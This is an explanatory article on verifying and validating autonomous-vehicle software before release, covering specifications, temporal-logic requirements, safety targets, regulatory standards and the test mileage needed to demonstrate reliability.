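# Verifying and validating autonomy software before deployment, and why this falls short as complexity grows

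## Design-time verification and validation, and what autonomy software is

Design-time verification and validation means checking a system before it goes into service. Engineers test the system, simulate it and sometimes prove theorems about it, and an assessor then uses the results to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Makers of aircraft and spacecraft have long worked this way. The same practice is now needed for software that drives cars and flies drones with little or no human help, and many researchers doubt that it is enough on its own.

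### The basic terms

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and under which assumptions. Validation means showing that the specification and the system serve the real need in the real environment. NASA's guidance for systems engineers frames verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" If the specification for a hospital lift calls for a cabin 2.1 metres deep, measuring the cabin is verification. Validation is wheeling in an actual bed, with the drip stand and the nurse who walks beside it, because these may not fit even if the cabin meets the specification.

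Most of the evidence comes from testing, simulation and formal verification. Testing means running the real system and recording what happens, as when an inspector loads the lift to its rated weight and sends it to the top floor. It is the most resource-intensive method on NASA's list, and it yields data only at the points somebody chose to test. Simulation means running a mathematical model of reality. An architect can simulate a morning's passengers using a lift that hasn't been built yet and see how long they wait. Formal verification is mathematical proof, often by machine, that a model or program has a stated property in every case the model covers. For the lift, such a proof might establish that no order of button presses opens the doors between floors.

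Testing and simulation explore a finite subset of what a system can do, whereas model checking, an automated form of proof, examines every execution that a model of the system allows. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using proof on a robot that inspects nuclear stores. However, the proof covers only what the model includes. If a lift's door sensor can stick in a way that the model leaves out, the proof remains correct, but the doors may still open onto the shaft.

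Design time covers everything before a system, or a new release of it, enters service. A release is one version of the software as deployed. Abeywickrama and colleagues treat the period after a modification as a separate phase, "evolution time", but someone must still decide whether the modified version may ship, so in practice each release has its own design time. A product whose design does not change needs only one. NASA, for example, runs its verification programme once per design, however many flight units it builds.

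### The autonomy stack

Autonomy software perceives its surroundings, decides and acts with little or no human intervention. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering association IEEE, distinguishes autonomy from automation. People tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system works out how. A robot that runs all day unattended in an assembly plant counts as automated, because the plant controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. Autonomy depends little on intelligence, so even a fairly unintelligent machine is autonomous if it makes its own decisions in a complex environment.

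Engineers usually build this software as a stack, a series of functions in which each feeds the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical version for a car:

- Sensing and localisation: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and the software fixes the car's position on a map.
- Perception: the software turns the data into objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead.
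- Prediction: it forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds.
- Planning: it chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car.
- Control: it converts that path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

Some developers have begun to merge these layers. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to actuator with one neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has taken a middle course. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned encoders that fuse the sensor data, a learned decoder that predicts other road users and generates trajectories, and a separate validation layer that checks each trajectory. Waymo found its earlier collection of specialised modules unmaintainable at scale, according to its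 *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but it also rejects a pure camera-to-steering network because it is hard to tell how such a network reaches its decisions.

Merging modules leaves an assessor fewer interfaces to check, but also fewer places to attach a requirement. For example, an assessor cannot require the perception output to include every pedestrian if the software has no perception output. Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements inside its model partly because they allow correctness checks while the car drives.

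The running example is a small, invented driverless shuttle, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. It travels at 10 m/s. Its perception component is a camera detector, a neural network that picks out pedestrians at 30 m and runs 10 times a second. The shuttle takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 15 m to stop, 5 m during the reaction and 10 m under braking.

### What sets it apart from conventional control software

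Unlike a lift controller, which deals with a fixed set of buttons and sensors, a shuttle on a street has to deal with whatever turns up. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, compares cars with aircraft and argues that even if designers want the same degree of automation in both, they cannot predict every dangerous situation a car will face because road traffic is an open environment. Leahy and colleagues add that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know about.

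Autonomy software can also fail in situations that people anticipated. Sifakis reprints a list of 28 skills that the California PATH project proposed for self-driving cars, including responding to work zones and following police officers who direct traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo filed two recalls in November 2026 over much the same situations, which had been documented for at least eight years. Its cars could enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane, and one car had a collision after it followed an officer's directions and its view of the officer was then temporarily obstructed. An officer who drops out of view halfway through a signal is one of many variants of this situation, and a requirement to "follow the officer" doesn't specify what the car should do next.

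Learned components make the specification hard to write. As Sifakis observes, nobody develops an image classifier from a requirement stating how dogs and cats look different, so verification in the strict sense has nothing to compare the classifier with. The shuttle's detector has the same problem, since no engineer can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a US workshop series, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) accept that engineers may be able to prove a control module correct, but expect the evidence for neural-network perception to be statistical. That contrast is a little too strong today. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe an active field of tools that prove stated properties of trained networks. But they also list a language for specifying the correctness of a computer vision pipeline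 as work still to do, so the problem Sifakis describes remains.

Complexity also comes from the number of functions and the way they interact. Developers may tune perception to score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, a weakness that the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a brittle interface. A new detector for the shuttle could raise its average score by finding more parked cars in the distance, yet be no better at detecting a pedestrian near the kerb. Components that look adequate separately can also fail when combined. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which presents a framework for programming safe robots, describes a drone that flew repeatedly between four points under an off-the-shelf flight controller. The controller optimised for time, overshot during fast manoeuvres and took the drone into obstacles.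 Planning a clear route protects against such collisions only if developers have also bounded how far the drone can stray from it.

Finally, the software keeps changing. Aircraft makers, by contrast, certify a product that nobody may modify afterwards. Sifakis reports that they buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. Tesla was already updating its cars' software every month in 2018, which he says violates standards for critical systems, because those standards require engineers to fully establish that a product is trustworthy at design time. Waymo continuously flags poor driving, generates better alternatives as training data, tests the improved software in simulation and releases it after a safety review.

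A software update that fixes one behaviour needs its own evidence that the fix works. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles, into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix. The inquiry has not yet established why, but any checks done before the update did not settle whether it would work on the road.

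### The claim under examination

Because of these features, researchers often claim that design-time verification and validation alone cannot show that complex autonomy software is safe enough. The claim has three parts.

1. The safety target, meaning the highest rate of dangerous failures that people will accept, is too strict to demonstrate by testing.
2. Formal proof does not scale to the whole system.
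3. Results about the parts do not combine into a result about the whole.

Leahy and colleagues point out that to measure a very low accident rate on real roads, a developer would have to field the unverified system for a long time. Simulation only partly solves this problem. Waymo evaluates tens of billions of simulated miles but maintains that nothing replaces driving with no human in the car, because such driving reveals situations that simulation and human supervision obscure. The company has an interest in saying so, since it has more than 200 million driverless miles to advertise. But the claim is more credible than ordinary marketing because it also weakens the case Waymo can make from its own pre-release evidence.

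Proof is hard to scale to large systems because each added component multiplies the number of joint states the system can be in. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states, and an eleventh makes it a hundred billion. Researchers call this exponential growth "state explosion". *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of safety assurance for autonomous vehicles, gives it as a reason why even partial verification may be infeasible in some environments. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) had already called it impossible to check every state of adaptive software before fielding it. Good tools avoid checking states one at a time, so a high state count suggests that verification will be difficult but doesn't rule it out.

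An obvious remedy is to verify the components separately and combine the results. This works only if properties proved of the parts yield a property of the whole, which is called compositionality. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the method as "divide and conquer". Engineers give each component a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For example, the shuttle's planner might assume that perception reports every pedestrian within 30 m, and someone then has to show that perception guarantees this.

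Sifakis wrote in 2018 that intensive research had produced no automated method of this kind that required only a reasonable amount of computation. Gross (2016), in *Verification and Validation of Complex and Autonomous Systems*, a presentation from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, listed integrating different kinds of evidence among the largest challenges. Ten years later, Farrell and colleagues still call it an open question how to combine the outputs of different verification techniques coherently.

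Yet Desai and colleagues did verify a drone compositionally. They split the safety specification into a collision-free route, flight that stays close to the route, and a safe landing before the battery runs out, and proved that these three together guarantee the safety of the whole system. Their proof relies on runtime assurance, meaning monitors and simple fallback behaviour that limit what complex software can do while it operates. It also assumes stationary obstacles known in advance, no wind, and position estimates that are accurate within bounds. Composition is therefore possible where somebody can specify what perception guarantees and has grounds to believe it, but both are difficult on a street full of pedestrians.

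The part of the claim about combining results is the most important of the three. If engineers could combine the results for individual components into a result for the whole system, they could keep each proof small enough to finish and would have less left to show by testing.

Topcu and colleagues conclude that the sequence "design, verify, deploy" must change, because a system that learns can alter, while it runs, the knowledge that a design-time proof assumed. They propose that engineers instead "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design".

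## Setting the safety target and writing the specification

Before engineers can verify the shuttle, they have to decide what "safe enough" means for this vehicle on this route. They define where and when it may drive, list what could go wrong there, set the highest rate of dangerous failures they will accept, and turn each hazard into requirements that a test or proof can check. Every later test and proof compares the shuttle with this specification, so the shuttle can pass them all even if the specification is wrong.

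### Bounding the operating domain

The operating domain covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system has to work. The automotive definition that Leahy and colleagues quote also includes the time of day and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Suppose the shuttle's engineers limit it to a 3 km loop through a university campus, in daylight, on roads free of snow and ice, at no more than 10 m/s. They then don't need requirements for merging onto a motorway or detecting people at night.

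The shuttle's engineers can rule out snow, but they have much less control over the people on the loop. A student may step off the kerb while looking at a phone. In April 2026 WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed a correction to the draft guidance on new UN rules because an operating domain does not define traffic behaviour. The proposal appears in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

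### Listing the hazards

European Commission guidance for manufacturers divides the search for hazards into three parts: the objects and events a vehicle may meet, how well it detects them, and how it responds. Engineers work back from a hazard to its possible causes, and forward from a component failure to the hazards it could create. For the shuttle, working back from "hits a pedestrian" leads to a missed detection, a late braking command or worn brakes. Working forward from a false detection leads to a different hazard, a sudden, unnecessary stop that can throw a standing passenger to the floor.

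The search has to cover whatever is "reasonably foreseeable", which the Commission treats as a continuum. For example, a car ahead may brake normally, brake harder than the traffic warrants, or, in an extremely unlikely case, cut in and brake fully on a clear, fast road. The Commission wants analysts to include every scenario they generate in the risk analysis, even if they then label it implausible, so that they don't drop any by accident. However, its guidance contains no method for turning this long list into a catalogue of concrete tests.

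### Choosing a target rate

For life-critical systems, engineers have traditionally required a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours, as Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Sifakis gives about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for aircraft under current standards, around 10⁻⁶ for rockets, and 10⁻⁴ for best-effort systems. Per-mission probabilities and hourly rates are not directly comparable, since a probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight is equivalent to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

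The aircraft figure comes from accident history and an assumed number of failure conditions. According to AMC 25.1309, the European certification guidance for large aeroplanes, serious accidents had historically happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted all the system failures in a new design together to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which left 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

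For road vehicles, regulators use human driving as the starting point for safety targets. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria but must take into account accident data, the state of the art and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles". A footnote in the 2022 text suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. The Commission's guidance also lets manufacturers allow for the public being less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles than of crashes by human drivers.

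The shuttle's target is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A dangerous failure is one that could kill or seriously injure someone. At 10 m/s, the shuttle would cover 360 million km in that time, about 220 million miles. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so the target is roughly twice as strict per mile, and stricter still because not every dangerous failure kills. But the American average includes drunk drivers and motorway speeds. A sober driver circling a campus at 36 km/h probably has a much lower death rate, and the target could look lax by comparison.

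### From a rate to requirements

Leahy and colleagues show how a rate becomes a set of requirements, using the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. In a conventional system, engineers break such a requirement down into reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system, but they first need to know how often each hazard arises.

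Suppose the shuttle's engineers allot 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, half of the target, to pedestrians in its path. If somebody steps into the path once every 10 hours on average, the shuttle may mishandle at most one encounter in 2 million. If people step out ten times as often, as they might at the start of term, the limit becomes one in 20 million. A shuttle that barely met its target during the holidays would then miss it with the same software.

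Butler and Finelli extend the conversion to single inputs. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, at ten inputs per second, leaves 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. This calculation counts every wrong output as a system failure, which would be too strict for the shuttle. A pedestrian comes into view at 30 m and the shuttle needs 15 m to stop, so its detector has about 15 images in which to find the person. The engineers can't just multiply the 15 miss probabilities together, though, because consecutive images are similar, and a detector that misses a person in one will often miss them in the next.

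### One requirement in temporal logic

The engineers also need to state what the shuttle must do in each encounter. Take the requirement "whenever a pedestrian is in the path, the shuttle stops before reaching them". To give a proof tool something to work with, they can write it in linear temporal logic, a notation for how the truth of simple statements changes over time. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, build formulas from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the traffic light is green" that are true or false at each step and contain no smaller statements. The shuttle needs three of them:

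- P: a pedestrian is in the path.
- S: the shuttle is stationary.
- R: the shuttle has reached the pedestrian.

The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A first attempt might be □(P ⇒ ◇S), which means that whenever a pedestrian is in the path, the shuttle eventually stops. A shuttle that hits the pedestrian and stops ten seconds later satisfies this formula.

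The missing idea is "before", and the operator U, "until", supplies it. The formula a U b is true if b becomes true at some step and a holds at every step before that one. The engineers can now write □(P ⇒ (¬R U S)), meaning that the shuttle does not reach the pedestrian at any step before it is stationary. This still leaves a loophole, because "until" places no condition on a at the final step. A shuttle that comes to rest at the very step when it touches the pedestrian passes. Closing the loophole gives

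□(P ⇒ (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))).

No shuttle can satisfy this on a real street. If somebody steps out 8 m ahead, a vehicle that needs 15 m to stop will hit them whatever its software does. The engineers have to add an assumption, for example that nobody enters the path within 15 m of the shuttle. With D as that assumption, the specification becomes □D ⇒ □(…), where the brackets contain the requirement. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if one person breaks the assumption once, any behavior by the shuttle satisfies the specification for the whole run.

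The proposition P is the hardest to define. Engineers can determine S from wheel speed and R from distance or contact, but the shuttle's camera provides only grids of brightness values, about six million numbers for a two-megapixel colour image. A formula that picked out pedestrians from those numbers would have to include a child on a scooter and a man half hidden by an umbrella, but exclude the life-size figure on a bus advertisement. "In the path" is no easier to define, because a woman waiting at the kerb may step into the path a second later, so applying the phrase requires predicting what she will do.

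Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write "no collision" as a formula for a car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US robot-car competition. The formula requires that the car's footprint never overlap the region that other vehicles and obstacles occupy. It is exact because they include that region in the state of the system, but on the road the software has to estimate the region from its sensors.

Engineers can make P checkable by replacing it with "the detector reports a pedestrian in the planned path". A tool can then verify the formula, but a shuttle with a dead camera also satisfies it, because its detector never reports a pedestrian and so the formula never requires it to brake. The formula therefore protects pedestrians only if the detector works, and specifying the detector, a neural network, is a separate problem. Leahy and colleagues make a similar point about a rule to stop ten feet from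 a pedestrian, which involves what a system perceives, decides and does. They think verification may be feasible within any one of these levels but hard across them. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

### Wrong requirements, missing requirements and false assumptions

A proof covers only what its model includes, and Butler and Finelli write that software is correct or incorrect only "with respect to its specification". A proof can therefore be flawless even when the specification fails in any of three ways.

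A requirement can be wrong. The shuttle formula requires the vehicle to stop even for a pedestrian who crosses 30 m ahead and is back on the pavement a second later. The shuttle would pass every test and proof derived from the formula, and the engineers would probably learn of the error from passengers complaining about pointless stops. Requirements can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks, one advising a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and one forbidding drivers to cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked in a narrow lane with such a line, a car cannot pass it without breaking one of the rules.

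A specification can omit a necessary requirement. Suppose a crowd gathers on the road and the shuttle stops for it across the exit of a fire station. The shuttle still satisfies the formula while it blocks the exit, because nobody wrote that it must keep the exit clear. Engineers derive tests from requirements, so no test fails either, and the first sign of the omission may be a delayed fire engine. The Commission accepts in its guidance that unsafe scenarios can remain that no explicit requirement covers. Waymo's recalls over closed lanes and police directions may be examples, if nobody had specified what the car must do in each variant of these situations.

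An assumption about the environment can be false. The shuttle's stopping distance assumes braking at 5 m/s². On wet leaves it might manage only 3 m/s² and need about 22 m to stop, so it would hit somebody who stepped out 18 m ahead, even though the proof had covered that distance. Such errors tend to appear when a system moves from a model to real hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Engineers formalised 20 requirements for the arm and checked them with a proof tool and runtime monitors. Experiments on a physical testbed then exposed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

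Formal methods help with some of these errors. If engineers formalise both Singapore rules, a tool can show that no strategy satisfies them together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues think that questioning a design early in this way is often more valuable than the final guarantee. But the tool cannot determine which rule should give way, or detect that a fire station is missing from the model.

### What standards and regulators require before release

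DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US aviation standards body RTCA, assumes that good requirements exist. Developers assign aircraft software a level based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be, then trace each requirement down to code and tests, with more rigour at higher levels. They don't have to demonstrate a failure rate for the software itself. This approach suits a flight-control law, but the shuttle's detector has no lines of code that correspond to "recognise a pedestrian".

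ISO 21448 covers harm that a vehicle causes when nothing in it has broken, for instance because a detector performs poorly in low sun. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. Developers must find unknown hazardous scenarios, then show that the risk from the known ones and any they may have missed is acceptably low. UL 4600, from the US safety organisation UL, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address but sets no minimum level of driving performance.

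The UN's vehicle-standards forum took a similar approach when it adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The January draft contained no single performance threshold, as the law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under proposed wording recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, and no approach would count as better than another.

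This leaves the shuttle's maker to propose 10⁻⁷ per hour and defend it. Two makers could choose different baselines and both satisfy an assessor. A fixed number would make comparison easier, but it would achieve little if nobody could show before release that a system met it.

In the EU, manufacturers must show compliance with general performance requirements and with tests for specific traffic scenarios, and estimate the risk that remains. Under the Commission's guidance, they add up this residual risk across scenarios and compare the total with their acceptance threshold. An amendment by the European Commission (2026) also requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and other organisations involved in development, so that the safety management system covers them. This would matter to a shuttle maker that bought its detector from another company.

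| Document | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | 2011 edition; US and European authorities accept it as a means of compliance |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | 2022 edition; a voluntary standard that the Commission's guidance cites |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, chiefly vehicles | Third edition, 2023; voluntary |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving | Adopted in June 2026; countries must bring it into their own law |
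| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated vehicles | Awaiting the end of an objection period in late January 2027 |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in the EU | In force, as amended in March 2026 |

The United Nations notification (2026) sets the timetable for Regulation No. 185, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 leaves more to each country. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In January, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, used its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) to ask for public comments on the draft, including on possible conflicts with existing US standards.

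### Narrowing the operating domain

Engineers can make the specification much more tractable by shrinking the operating domain. If they fence the shuttle's lane, they can replace "pedestrian" with "any solid object more than 20 cm tall", which a lidar can measure without recognising anything. Halving the speed to 5 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 15 m to 5 m, which makes it far more plausible that nobody will step out within that distance. The shuttle would stop in about 7 m even on wet leaves.

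This makes the service worse for passengers. A lap of the 3 km loop takes ten minutes instead of five, and the shuttle stops for every cardboard box. A ban on driving in the dark or the rain would reduce service even more. If the university wants 16 hours of service a day, but only 12 of them are in daylight on average and it rains a quarter of the time, the shuttle would run for 9 hours.

A narrow domain also requires the shuttle to detect when it is leaving the domain and respond safely. If rain starts halfway round the loop, the shuttle must detect it and decide whether to crawl back or stop where it is. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect that a vehicle is braking less sharply than it should, but cannot by itself choose between braking earlier, avoiding hazardous conditions and stopping. They also want methods to distinguish a system that has left its domain from one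 whose model describes the domain badly. The shuttle could be on its loop in permitted weather and still meet wet leaves that nobody had thought to exclude.

Operators usually want to widen a domain later, but the existing evidence doesn't automatically apply to the wider domain. Topcu and colleagues hold that an assurance argument is useful only in the context it was made for. If the university takes down the fence, "any solid object" no longer distinguishes a person about to cross from a lamp post beside the road, and the engineers again have to define a pedestrian.

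## Demonstrating the safety target by test hours

The most direct way to show that the shuttle meets its target is to drive it in realistic conditions and count the dangerous failures. The target allows one per 10 million hours, so the engineers should expect to see none in any test they can afford. They therefore need to know how many hours without a dangerous failure would justify claiming that the shuttle meets the target.

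### The zero-failure formula

Assume that dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour, and that one failure has no effect on when the next one occurs. The probability of driving for t hours without any failure is then e^(−λt). A dangerous shuttle could survive a short test by luck, so the engineers make the test long enough that a shuttle with a failure rate of λ would rarely get through it. If C is the confidence they want, they set e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C and solve for t:

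t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must last three times the average interval between failures that the engineers want to claim. For the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 30 million hours. A hundred shuttles driving day and night log 876,000 hours a year and would take 34 years. At the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would take about 3,400 years. Lowering the confidence to 50% would shorten the shuttle's test to 8 years, but a shuttle with a failure rate exactly at the target would then pass half the time.

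*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the shuttle is 95% likely to be safe.

A shuttle can meet the safety target and still fail this test. One that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing the 30 million hours without a failure, and one that is ten times better than required still has a 26% chance of failing. After one failure, the engineers would need 47 million hours in total, or 54 years, to make the same claim.

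The test conditions also have to match those of the service. Littlewood (2000) warns in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that these methods cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. If the shuttle runs only in dry daylight, about 9 hours a day, the testing would take 91 years instead of 34. A hundred shuttles on a 3 km loop would also be only 30 m apart, and students would cross in front of a continuous line of shuttles quite differently than in front of a single one.

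For modest targets, the formula requires a feasible amount of testing. Littlewood calculates that claiming an average of 10,000 hours between failures with 99% confidence requires about 46,000 failure-free hours, which 100 machines would complete in under three weeks.

### Waiting for one failure

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this reasoning to aircraft-grade software. They took a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average, and calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure. The wait is 1.14 million years with one unit under test, about 114,000 years with 10 units, 11,400 years with 100 and 114 years with 10,000.

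Even these durations are too short for a sound conclusion, because a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate. Reaching 95% confidence would take a test three times as long with no failures. Butler and Finelli also thought that fault-tolerant systems would usually be too expensive for testers to run more than ten units.

Testers can save time on slow systems by feeding in inputs faster than they arrive in service. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run one every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing covers more than a million years' worth of inputs. But a flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, as does the shuttle's detector, so testing at that rate saves no time. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

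### Testing, fixing and testing again

In practice, engineers who see a failure fix its cause and continue testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rate after each fix and extend it to predict the reliability of the latest version. In principle, this requires less testing than testing that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.00077 with six removed. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value, so programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input that the 10-hour mission requires. The last of those bugs would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the time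 ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Growth models look more useful at the shuttle's less demanding target. Program A1's curve reaches 10⁻⁷ per hour after 18 fixes, and 100 shuttles would find the last of these bugs in about three years rather than 34. But this result extrapolates across eight orders of magnitude from a curve fitted to six points. It also assumes that later fixes help as much as earlier ones and that the final fix worked.

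Littlewood gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In one command-and-control system, the average time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 seconds to 1,054, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years.

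A fix can also add a new fault, and the earlier test record doesn't limit how dangerous that fault might be. If the shuttle's engineers rewrite the braking logic after a failure, the test hours before the change provide little evidence about the new code. According to Littlewood, the conservative approach is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free time since then. The engineers must then apply the zero-failure formula again, starting from zero hours.

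### How many miles a car would need

Road vehicles have a less strict safety target than aircraft, so demonstrating it takes less testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate has since ranged between about 1.1 and 1.4, which would require 214 to 272 million miles.

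Those miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than the average driver. Measuring their death rate takes much longer. The random error in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√x. Reducing that to 20% requires a count of 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100.

If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, proving it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. This figure allows for a 20% chance that the study misses the difference. Less severe outcomes need far fewer miles because they are more common:

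| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

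The human benchmark also changes during such a long test. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen by more than a third by 2013, so a fleet tested over that period would have had to meet a lower rate at the end than at the start.

Cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers need billions of test miles to prove it. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's figure rises to 215 billion miles. A large improvement is much easier to prove. A car with 80% fewer deaths than the 2013 average would have to drive roughly 580 million miles to have a better than 80% chance of showing that it beats the average. A hundred test cars would need 26 years to drive this far, but a large commercial service could do it in three.

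### What prior evidence can contribute

By the time road tests begin, the shuttle's engineers have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps proved some properties of the control software. Bayesian statistics offers a way to include this evidence. An assessor uses it to choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates the prior as test results come in.

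Littlewood reports that he and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that, without useful prior evidence, t hours of testing without a failure support only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t hours. If every failure rate seems equally plausible initially, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is 1/2 when s = t. After a failure-free year with 100 shuttles, the engineers could claim only a 50% chance of a second failure-free year.

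A simple extension treats prior evidence as extra failure-free hours, b, which the engineers add to the test hours, t. Suppose they want an even chance that the system will run for 10 million hours without a dangerous failure, but can test it for only 876,000 hours. They then need prior evidence worth about 9.1 million hours, so they must already believe almost the whole claim before the test begins, and the test adds little support.

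Such a belief is hard to justify. Littlewood accepts that good development practice is necessary but finds little data linking any particular practice to the reliability it achieves. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, assessors of the reactor's shutdown software had evidence from the development process, intensive testing and an unusually large analysis of the code. The consensus was that this evidence supported a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands, but not the one per 10,000 originally required.

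Zhao and colleagues, including Strigini, developed a more careful way to use prior evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states one limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver", rather than a complete prior. Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The requirement is lower because the test only has to roughly double the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

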